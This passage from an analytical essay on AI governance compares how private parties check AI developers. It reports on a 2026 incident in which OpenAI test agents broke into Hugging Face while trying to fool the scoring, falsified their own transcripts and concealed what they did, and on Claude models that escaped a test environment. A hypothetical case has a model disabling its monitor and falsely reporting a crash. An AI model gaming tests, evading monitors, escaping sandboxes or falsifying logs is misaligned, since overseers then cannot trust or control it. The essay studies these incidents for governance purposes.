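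Hugging Face's announcement put pressure on OpenAI, although Hugging Face was defending itself rather than checking an AI developer, and did not know at first that one was involved. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. When OpenAI got in touch again on 20 July, about credentials that its agents had collected, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI went public the next day, which was quick, but staying silent would have been a big risk because Hugging Face also held some of the evidence.

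Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and called for "radical transparency". He had good reason to be polite because OpenAI was a customer, but he was probably right about its intent.

### OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI's staff had the earliest warnings and the power to stop the tests, but for weeks they let them continue. As House Democrats later wrote, two employees had already told executives that monitoring was too weak. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was a better opportunity to stop the tests, because the staff who investigated it correctly identified the test, the message board and the agents' route through the network.

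It's easy to judge them too harshly in hindsight, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, so an alert from one is less alarming than it sounds. But OpenAI's planned changes suggest that its procedures were also at fault. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, whereas previously someone had to make the case for stopping. OpenAI also says it will clarify who has the authority to order a pause, which implies that this was not clear enough before.

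Once OpenAI's staff recognised the problem in July, they acted quickly. They began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved. The only people who stopped the agents at their source worked for OpenAI.

Some of the people best placed to catch the next incident lost their jobs. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Around the start of October OpenAI fired three researchers, two of whom had worked on the breach.

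### What METR could see

OpenAI invited outside investigators in about a week after it publicly disclosed the incident. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at its offices between 29 July and 16 August. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the work.

The team read, or had AI read, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 that it had chosen by a simpler and broader search.

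The investigation also changed the explanation of the breach. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's, reported that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. METR found that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers better might therefore not have stopped them.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven questions about the agents, such as which models they ran on, how they collaborated, and whether they concealed what they did. The investigation did not cover the sightings in May, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans for preventing another breach. METR could therefore explain why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. The staff's reasons matter most for judging the company, but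 OpenAI was still reviewing its own conduct when the two reports came out.

METR's evidence had other weaknesses. Some agents had looked for ways to tamper with their own transcripts, and METR estimates that agents had deliberately falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out that an agent had erased something without leaving a trace. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. Re-checking a sample with another developer's model would have helped, although OpenAI might have objected to giving a competitor's model its transcripts.

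METR took no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR says the text points out every redaction that was important to its conclusions. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stands by its findings, and there is no sign that it softened any of them. But any evaluator who needs an invitation has the same reason to be gentle, including the embedded evaluators who arrived at Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn.

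### Customers, investors and insurers

It is hard to tell whether customers, investors or insurers reacted. When the media expose a fraud at a listed company, its share price usually falls within a day or two, and anyone can see by how much. OpenAI had not yet listed its shares, so it had no public share price to fall on 21 July. An investor could have complained to Sam Altman privately, and an insurer could have waited until OpenAI's next policy renewal to ask harder questions.

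According to OpenAI, the breach did not affect customers' data or interrupt their service, so they had little reason of their own to leave. Some may have left anyway. But a bank doesn't normally announce that it has moved its work to another developer, and a few thousand subscribers who left over safety would be hard to distinguish from the many who switch whenever a stronger model comes out. Even if some customers did punish OpenAI, a penalty that other developers can't see will do little to deter them.

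### Anthropic searches its own records

Rivals did not detect the breach, but some people in the industry pressed OpenAI to explain it. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the breach. OpenAI then promised to publish a technical report, and published it a month later. It might have published the report anyway, but promising it publicly made it harder to drop quietly.

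Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and later a fourth. The models had reached the internet from a test environment that a third party supplied, so involving an outsider had not prevented the problem.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any. Finding such incidents takes either a search of every transcript or a good idea of where to look, and OpenAI's disclosure had just given Anthropic that idea. Anthropic could also publish its cases with less embarrassment after OpenAI had admitted to something worse. Quite possibly, neither company would have disclosed anything that summer if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

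### What public bodies added

Public bodies responded after the private parties had disclosed the breach. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to "ban superintelligence" among the responses. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and in late September the White House obtained the voluntary accord.

The United Nations already had a panel that could examine the breach, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review their findings. On 21 September, two months after OpenAI's announcement, the panel published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). In the summary, the panel calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. It worries more that agents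 may develop their own goals because of how developers now train them, and may then deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did. It concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can control more capable agents.

The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It had no more information than METR about what OpenAI's staff did in May and June, and it reviewed options for governments without recommending any. Its most useful point for private checks may be that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

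In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem and neglected companies' legal liability. They have a point, because people at OpenAI decided to let the test continue in June, and better-behaved models would not fix how a company makes such decisions. But the panel is right that a company can't rely on its staff to catch everything if its models keep learning to cheat and hide it.

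The panel's independence was also in question, even though it was public. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

Set against the four parts of a check, the parties did as follows:

| Party | Detected | Challenged | Stopped | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The break-in, within days | Called for openness afterwards | At most, the intrusion into its own systems | Replaced stolen credentials |
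| OpenAI's staff | Warning signs from May, the breach on 20 July | Two warned executives beforehand | The tests, from 19 July | Rebuilt OpenAI's damaged systems |
| METR and Redwood Research | No, but explained it later | Asked for better data and got it | No | No |
| Customers, investors and insurers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rivals | Only Anthropic's own incidents | Industry executives asked for details | No | No |
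| Public bodies | No | Questions from Congress, a lawsuit from California | No | No |

Only private parties, therefore, detected and stopped the incident, but no private party outside OpenAI could force it to stop a test or hand over a document. California can at least demand documents and ask a court for an order.

### Incidents that nobody reports

One case shows that a developer's staff can see warning signs for weeks without stopping, but it can't show how often this happens. It is also weak evidence of whether a developer would stop something profitable, because the main model in the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Shutting it down cost much less than withdrawing a product would have.

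The case is also unusual because it became public. By 5 July, agents had already taken control of a service inside OpenAI. OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw they had used, and then let the tests resume. If the agents had gone no further, the public might never have heard about it. Agents had also used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face's website on 26 May, in a separate episode that OpenAI described in its August report. The report refers to another company, whose customer's account the agents used, only as "Organization 1".

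Hugging Face was also unusually well equipped to notice an attack by AI agents, and it investigated the intrusion largely using AI. A small hospital might have noticed nothing, or blamed an ordinary hacker. The only evidence that an AI developer was responsible might then be in the developer's own transcripts, which is where Anthropic found its incidents once it looked.

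## Arrangements that combine several private parties

In the Hugging Face breach, the company that noticed the intrusion could not stop OpenAI's tests, and the investigators who understood the intrusion best arrived after the tests had ended. Several proposals would combine knowledge, money and the power to halt a developer in one arrangement. They differ mainly in who chooses the people in charge and what happens if a developer refuses to obey them.

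### Licensed private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set a target, for example that a model must refuse nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. It would license private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would design their own tests and compete for developers' business. They could have the power to demand audits, fine developers or revoke a developer's permission to operate. The government would oversee the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

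Clark and Hadfield hoped that competition would produce better and cheaper tests than a government agency could. But a developer that chooses its regulator may pick the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later collapsed.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled whether the government could prevent this by paying regulators in the right way. In their model, each regulator chooses whether to be thorough, which costs it 1 more than being lazy. A thorough regulator catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time, and a lazy one never does. Developers gain speed by skipping safety work, but a regulator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a careful one. Developers see which kind of regulator they face before choosing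 whether to skip safety work. In the cases that matter most, they do the work if their regulator is thorough and skip it if their regulator is lazy.

The government can't tell the two kinds of regulator apart. If it has 1.2 to spend on each developer that a regulator oversees, the regulators' profits depend on how it pays them:

| How the government pays | Thorough regulator's profit | Lazy regulator's profit |
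|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe developer | −1 | 0 |
| Always, but takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe developer | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying every regulator fails because lazy ones get the money too. Paying only for catches, which Bova and colleagues call a bounty, also fails. Developers behave well around a thorough regulator, so it catches nobody and never earns back what it spent. Regulators learn not to be thorough, and developers stay reckless. The refundable payment works because it rewards a regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour, even if it catches nobody.

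The paper's simulation had 50 regulators and 50 developers, who tended to copy whoever was doing best. With bounties, developers behaved as if there were no regulators. Refundable payments made many but not all regulators thorough. Once developers had become careful out of habit, lazy regulators could keep their payments too, and some recklessness returned.

Refundable payments depend on the government finding out what regulators miss, and the model assumes that it always does. If the government re-checked only a random tenth of their work, a lazy regulator would keep nine-tenths of its payments on average, so being thorough would earn more only if the payment were more than ten times the cost of thoroughness. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would itself need to be able to monitor advanced AI. That weakens the case for private regulators as a substitute for public expertise,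 though re-checking a sample takes fewer government experts than doing all the testing.

In the model, regulators also give up when they can't deter developers, because they lose too many payments. The paper presents this as an advantage over a government agency, which would keep slowing developers down even where the risk was small and speed was worth more. Having regulators give up is much less attractive when the harm falls on outsiders, and the paper supports larger payments then. It doesn't model collusion. It suggests that many regulators would be harder for a developer to capture than one, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a leading AI model today.

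California considered a weaker version of the idea. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025 with the support of the nonprofit Fathom, would have had the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers could have used it as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year. The defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would have encouraged them just as much to look for a lenient certifier, and it would have taken away some of the few legal rights that third parties have. Making the certifying bodies share the liability would have fixed much of this.

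In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring an outside test of every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing, and the government could then block or reverse a release. This is a stronger check than a market of regulators alone, because a developer that found a lenient tester would still have to satisfy the government.

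### A standards body that developers pay for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, who fund it through fees. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public must by law belong to it, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

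As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes it, the body would work like this:

- **Membership.** Any organisation whose model scores above a threshold on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier lab, whatever its country and whether or not it publishes its weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.
- **Money and control.** Most of the funding would come from industry. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, under federal oversight.
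- **Testing.** Labs would share each model up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets around its safeguards. It would update the tests about every three months.
- **Power to stop.** At first there would be none, because labs would take part voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown.

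The idea attracted unusually broad support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and so did David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had generally opposed licensing AI (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began to discuss it, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of that month they reportedly had a name for it, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

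Meta was not part of these talks. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed out of a voluntary body, it could release models without waiting 30 days, and the members would soon resent having to wait.

The best argument for the body is that it could afford people who understand the models and the computing power to test them properly. The federal government has struggled to keep a director at its own testing centre. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned in July after about three months. A body outside the government could hire people from the industry without these problems.

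The case against the body is that its members would control it. They would pay for it, and Hassabis expects the tests to be developed in consultation with them until the body can write its own. FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year, although a consulting firm that works with investors' lawyers thought at least 13 firms deserved it.

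Wall Street's earlier record of self-regulation is worse. In 1792 a group of New York stockbrokers agreed not to charge clients less than a set commission. The stock exchange that grew out of their agreement enforced minimum commissions until 1975, when the SEC abolished them after supervising the exchange for about 40 years. So federal oversight can correct a self-regulating industry, but it may take decades, and AI developers could do a great deal of harm in that time.

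A voluntary AI body's penalties would also be weaker than FINRA's because, like a mutual insurer, it could expel a member but not stop it from selling its models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Amodei wants an agency that can block releases from its first day. Kahn also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the system compulsory, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the standards. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) interviews Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who would also require companies to fix whatever the testers find.

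Hassabis's sequence makes some sense, because nobody should have to pass a test that doesn't work. But he doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the members decided, they would have a reason to keep finding faults in the tests. A law could avoid this by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless the government postponed that date.

### Second keys and board seats

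Another approach gives outsiders a share in the developer's decisions. To launch a missile, American crews need two officers to turn separate keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same rule for irreversible AI decisions, such as letting a system act faster than people can respond.

Suppose that two keyholders must both approve a release, and that each wrongly approves 20% of dangerous releases and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, together they let through 4% of dangerous releases instead of 20%, but they also hold up 19% of safe ones instead of 10%. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a model whose weights the public will download. It probably isn't for a small update to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, so the rule should apply only to a short list of decisions.

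The missile officers are a poor model in one respect, because both serve in the same air force. Their two keys protect against one officer who goes mad but not against a bad order from above. If a developer's chief executive and head of research each held a key, each could stop the other from acting carelessly, but both would still share the company's commercial interests. To protect against those interests, one key would have to belong to someone the company can't dismiss.

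Seats on the board let outsiders vote on decisions but not block them. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of any company with more than 2,000 staff, but the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties. At Volkswagen, the state of Lower Saxony also has two seats and 20% of the shareholder votes. Worker and public representatives therefore sat on the board while the company cheated on emissions tests, and neither group stopped it. Both groups had good reason to care about jobs in Volkswagen's factories, which depended on selling diesel cars, while people elsewhere who breathed the exhaust had no seat on the board.

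An AI developer's staff would probably elect more safety-minded directors than car workers would, but the staff own shares that would rise with a successful launch. A director appointed by an outside body to represent the public would be more independent. The White House accord calls for an independent board committee but lets each company choose its members. A lone public director would lose every contested vote, though, and could rarely reveal what she had learned, because directors have a duty to keep the company's secrets. She would be more useful if she had a limited power, such as the power to delay a release for 30 days and make the board answer her objections in writing. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have comparable powers when dealing with regulators.

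### AI as a fourth power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) extend the idea of shared power to all of society. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems already screen job applicants, set prices and decide what people read. They do so without claiming that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. Each actor can have economic, informational, legal or physical power, and they ask which actors can restrain which others. For instance, people can refuse to use an AI system, and companies can limit its abilities.

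Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow from American federalism to keep the four in balance. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area. A person could override the system in any high-stakes decision, and its authority to decide would expire unless someone renewed it. At the centre, oversight bodies could demand documents, the law could ban AI from decisions such as criminal sentencing, and companies that use AI would owe a duty to the people it affects.

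These measures would protect third parties more directly than anything else discussed here. A town that vetoed an AI system for sorting welfare claims would protect claimants who had never dealt with the developer. But a local veto covers only use, so it would not stop the developer from training or releasing the model, or stop a model from escaping from a test.

The framework is also much too general to serve as a procedure. The paper doesn't specify who would appoint the oversight bodies, who would pay for them, or whose decision would stand if a town and a national body disagreed. It treats all enterprises as one actor, so it leaves out how auditors, insurers and rival companies might restrain a developer. The AI systems don't fit Madison's argument, because a developer can retrain a model that gets in its way. The paper's list of ways AI "checks" the other actors includes manipulating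 people's choices and outpacing regulation, which few people would want a constitution to protect. The paper does warn that its scheme could turn into "governance theater", with many committees and few decisions.

### Three questions, three measures and three steps

Rosenbacke and colleagues start with something much smaller. They would have every developer, investor, regulator and user of advanced AI answer three questions in public:

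1. Which people in the organisation have the power to refuse, and who takes responsibility for going ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI starts building new AI too fast for people to check?

An acceptable answer contains a person's name, a date, and a number that someone else could measure. It also contains either a power to stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has used or tested one. These requirements are meant to be hard for a communications department to meet with polished language alone.

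Each question has a matching measure. For the first, a named person would sign every important decision before it takes effect. Each AI agent would also have an owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, and would stop on that date unless someone renewed it.

The second measure is a supervisor inside the company with access like an employee's and the power to halt a very large training run, the release of a very capable model, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the supervisors from it. A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named executive, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a deadline at each stage.

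For the third question, each developer would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and each review takes six months. After two years, the developer will have built six models, and a single team will have finished checking three. The authors call this backlog "review debt". They don't claim that a long review is a good one. A developer would also have to announce in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

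The measures would be introduced in three steps. First, a developer can, on its own, publish its answers, its two numbers and a list of who holds which powers, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. Second, a contract would give the supervisor its power to stop. The contract would take effect only after a set number of developers had joined, so that the first to sign would not be penalized. Third, a law would cover the companies that never sign.

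Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers to make supervision under the contract a condition of their funding, insurance, computing power and business. A developer that left the contract would then lose their support as well as its reputation. This is the most complete attempt to combine private checks, since it uses suppliers' leverage to act on evaluators' findings. It depends on each of those parties being willing to give up a deal, and it could prompt an antitrust suit like the one that AI subscribers brought in September.

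The independent body is the least convincing part of the plan. It would have five to seven members, from fields such as AI safety, public health, law and investment, and none from the companies it judges. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its money, and only the other members could remove a member. These are good protections, but the body would read developers' answers without inspecting their models, and it would also decide whether a supervisor's emergency stop should continue. That decision requires technical staff, whom the body wouldn't need just to read answers. Three of the plan's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they could gain if companies adopted it.

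### The designs compared

| Design | Independence | Access | Power to stop | Protection of third parties | Resistance to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | Low if developers choose their regulator, higher if the government assigns one | Whatever the licence requires | Yes, by law | As good as the government's targets | Fair, if the government re-checks their work |
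| Standards body, while voluntary | Low, because members pay and help to write the tests | Models up to 30 days before release | No | Indirect | Low |
| Standards body, once compulsory | Fair, if a federal agency can overrule it | The same | Can keep a model off the US market | Better, but limited to the dangers it tests for | Fair |
| Outside holder of a second key | Depends on who appoints the holder | Whatever the contract allows | Yes, for listed decisions | Only if the holder must consider them | Low, because there is one person to win over |
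| Worker and public directors | Workers depend on the company, public directors need not | Board papers | Only with a majority | Some, from public directors | Fair |
| Four-actor framework | Unspecified | Oversight bodies can demand documents | Over use, but not training or release | High, on paper | Unspecified |
| Supervisor under a contract | High | Like an employee's | Yes, until the developer leaves the contract | Fair, though the affected public has no seat | High, with pooled pay and published overrides |

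The designs that can stop a developer against its will all rely on a law. The supervisor comes closest without one.

### A disputed finding

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 30 days. Over the first 20 days, outside testers run it on 200 simulated office tasks. In three of them, the model switches off a program monitoring it and then reports that the program crashed. The testers call this deception. The developer's engineers think a fault in the simulation made the program appear to crash, and they finish a fix by day 25. The testers can run ten tasks a day.

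Under a voluntary standards body, the testers have five days left, enough for 50 tasks. The model behaves well in all of them, and the developer considers the matter closed. The testers ask for more time, because a model that still misbehaved in three of every 200 tasks would have a 47% chance of getting through 50 without a problem.

The request goes to the body's board. If rival developers have seats, some would gain from a delay, while others may have seen the same behaviour in their own models and not want a strict precedent. Even if the board backs the testers, the developer can release the model on day 30. Hassabis doesn't specify whether the body could publish its doubts. If passing were compulsory, the developer would have to wait, but only if the body had decided beforehand that 50 clean tasks were too few.

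Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' contract, the supervisor takes the finding to the named executive on day 20 and then to the board. Neither agrees to a delay, so on day 30 she halts the release. The contract leaves the length of the halt open, and she sets it at ten days. The independent body then has to decide whether to extend the halt, though perhaps none of its members knows how the simulation works. Suppose it takes the supervisor's advice and allows five more days. By day 45 the testers have run 200 new tasks. If all of them are clean, the engineers were probably right, because an unchanged model would produce 200 clean results only about 5% of the time. The supervisor then lifts the halt, which has delayed the developer by 15 days.

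Now suppose the model switches off the monitor twice more. The supervisor continues the halt, the developer appeals and loses, and retraining would take four months. A rival is about to release a comparable model. The developer could still withdraw from the contract and release its model the next day, unless its cloud company, insurer and largest customers had all made supervision a condition of their own contracts and were prepared to enforce it. If they had, it would lose the computing power it needs to run the model by withdrawing.

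## How private checks fail together

A supervision contract like the one in the last example can restrain a determined developer only if the developer's cloud company, insurer and largest customers all enforce it. They may all fail to enforce it at the same time if they are under the same pressure, for example because they all own shares in the developer or fear the same government. Similarly, inspectors who run the same tests miss the same faults.

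### The OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had more formal power over an AI developer than most checks get. It answered to no shareholders, owed its duties to the charity's mission, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders with no shares in the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned that evening after the four removed him as chairman.

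- **Friday.** The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and computing supplier, heard only minutes before the public did.
- **Saturday.** OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's safety practices. Investors pressed for Altman's return.
- **Sunday.** Talks about his return failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
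- **Monday.** Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- **Tuesday.** Late that night the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on.

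Staff and investors had a lot of money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered valuing their own stakes at zero. Microsoft's share price fell when the news broke. After Altman returned, the purchase went ahead in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had guarded against the wrong people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder who would adopt it offers to buy everyone's shares at a high price. A small shareholder may dislike the practice, but her few shares won't decide the outcome, so she takes the money. Managers who want to keep control therefore adopt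 the practice before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and the usual remedies take power away from shareholders.

Both AI developers did that, but they also gave shares, or a similar stake in future profits, to their staff and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power. The chapter calls these staff and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

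Owning shares changes which risks an employee will accept. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of doubling a developer's value and a 30% chance of destroying it. An engineer with $5 million of shares would gain $2 million on average from the plan. A colleague with only a salary, who would lose $400,000 in pay if the company failed, would lose $120,000 on average. Skilled AI researchers can find another job within days, so even the colleague may not worry much.

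The chapter considers giving staff more shares when the company meets safety targets. But somebody would have to measure safety, and shares that vest after three years don't discourage a risk that takes ten years to appear. The chapter also finds a weakness in Anthropic's trust. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic and large groups of its shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue trustees for losing them money, but are unlikely to sue over an unsafe release that is profitable.

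Altman's supporters can answer that the staff and investors were also acting as a check, on a board that had used its greatest power without explaining why. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, found in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority. But it also found that the directors had rushed, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had acted because they no longer trusted him rather than because of concerns about product safety. Toner didn't give her reasons publicly until that May, when she said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

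The answer is good for the first weekend. The employees' letter complained, fairly, that the board had given them no written evidence. But it demanded Altman's return and the directors' resignations. People who mainly wanted to know whether the board was right would have asked for an inquiry instead. A board that expects to use this power should have evidence it can publish the same day. It should also have a promise from its main computing supplier not to hire away the staff, which OpenAI's board would have struggled to get from Microsoft.

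### People without a contract

Most people whom an AI system could harm have nothing to withhold from its developer. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that for months ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. According to the lawsuit, she had never used ChatGPT. She had no subscription to cancel and no reason to complain to OpenAI about conversations she didn't know were happening.

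A lawsuit gives people like her family some leverage afterwards. It can force a developer to hand over records and pay damages, and a class action lets thousands of people with small losses share one lawyer, which partly solves the problem Olson described. Lawsuits can also lead developers to change their products. In August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old user who had killed himself sued OpenAI, and within about a week the company announced parental controls, though the publicity probably mattered as much as the legal claim.

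Lawsuits do much less about risks that have not yet hurt anyone. In 2021 the US Supreme Court considered 8,185 people whom the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. It let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose false labels had stayed in TransUnion's files. By the same reasoning, a federal court would probably award nothing to people whom a developer's model nearly harmed. Others will never find out that they have a claim. A job applicant rejected by forty employers may not know that all of them used the same AI model to screen applications.

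Campaign groups can act earlier, and they have had the most success opposing data centres. The AI Now Institute credits local activists with pauses in construction in Chile and the Netherlands. In Indiana, the Citizens Action Coalition has called for a moratorium on the largest new data centres. These groups have leverage because a data centre needs land, water, electricity and usually a permit, and a local authority might refuse any of them.

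Local opposition doesn't always stop a data centre. In Memphis, residents of historically Black neighbourhoods with high rates of asthma fought the pollution from xAI's data centre. The county still permitted 15 gas turbines there in 2025, and xAI put the turbines for its next project just across the state line in Mississippi. *Fortune* reported in May 2026 that a Michigan farm town had voted down a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and that construction had started weeks later. The project's property company had sued the town, which settled.

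Even a successful campaign protects the neighbours of a data centre rather than everyone its models might harm. Neighbours bargain over noise, water and electricity bills, and may accept a quieter building used to train the same model. Releasing a model needs no planning permission, so campaigners who worry about the model have no comparable permit to contest.

A party with leverage sometimes uses it to protect people who have none. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, most of whom had never been Anthropic's customers. But the people protected could not have required either company to act or stopped it from changing its mind.

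### When a developer needs fewer people

Ball argues that power has always depended on many people's cooperation. A ruler needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and workers willing to pay taxes. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume's observation that only opinion supports rulers. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and data centres can produce the revenue, a state may no longer have to bargain with its people. Ball thinks this could happen even while people continue to vote.

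Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, applied the same argument to companies in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours. Anyone who wants to launch a coup or run Amazon needs many people to agree to help, which limits how outrageous the project can be. Money can't easily remove this limit, because finding suitable people takes time, organisations become unwieldy as they grow, and the number of adults can't be increased quickly. But a company with enough computing power can copy an AI worker immediately.

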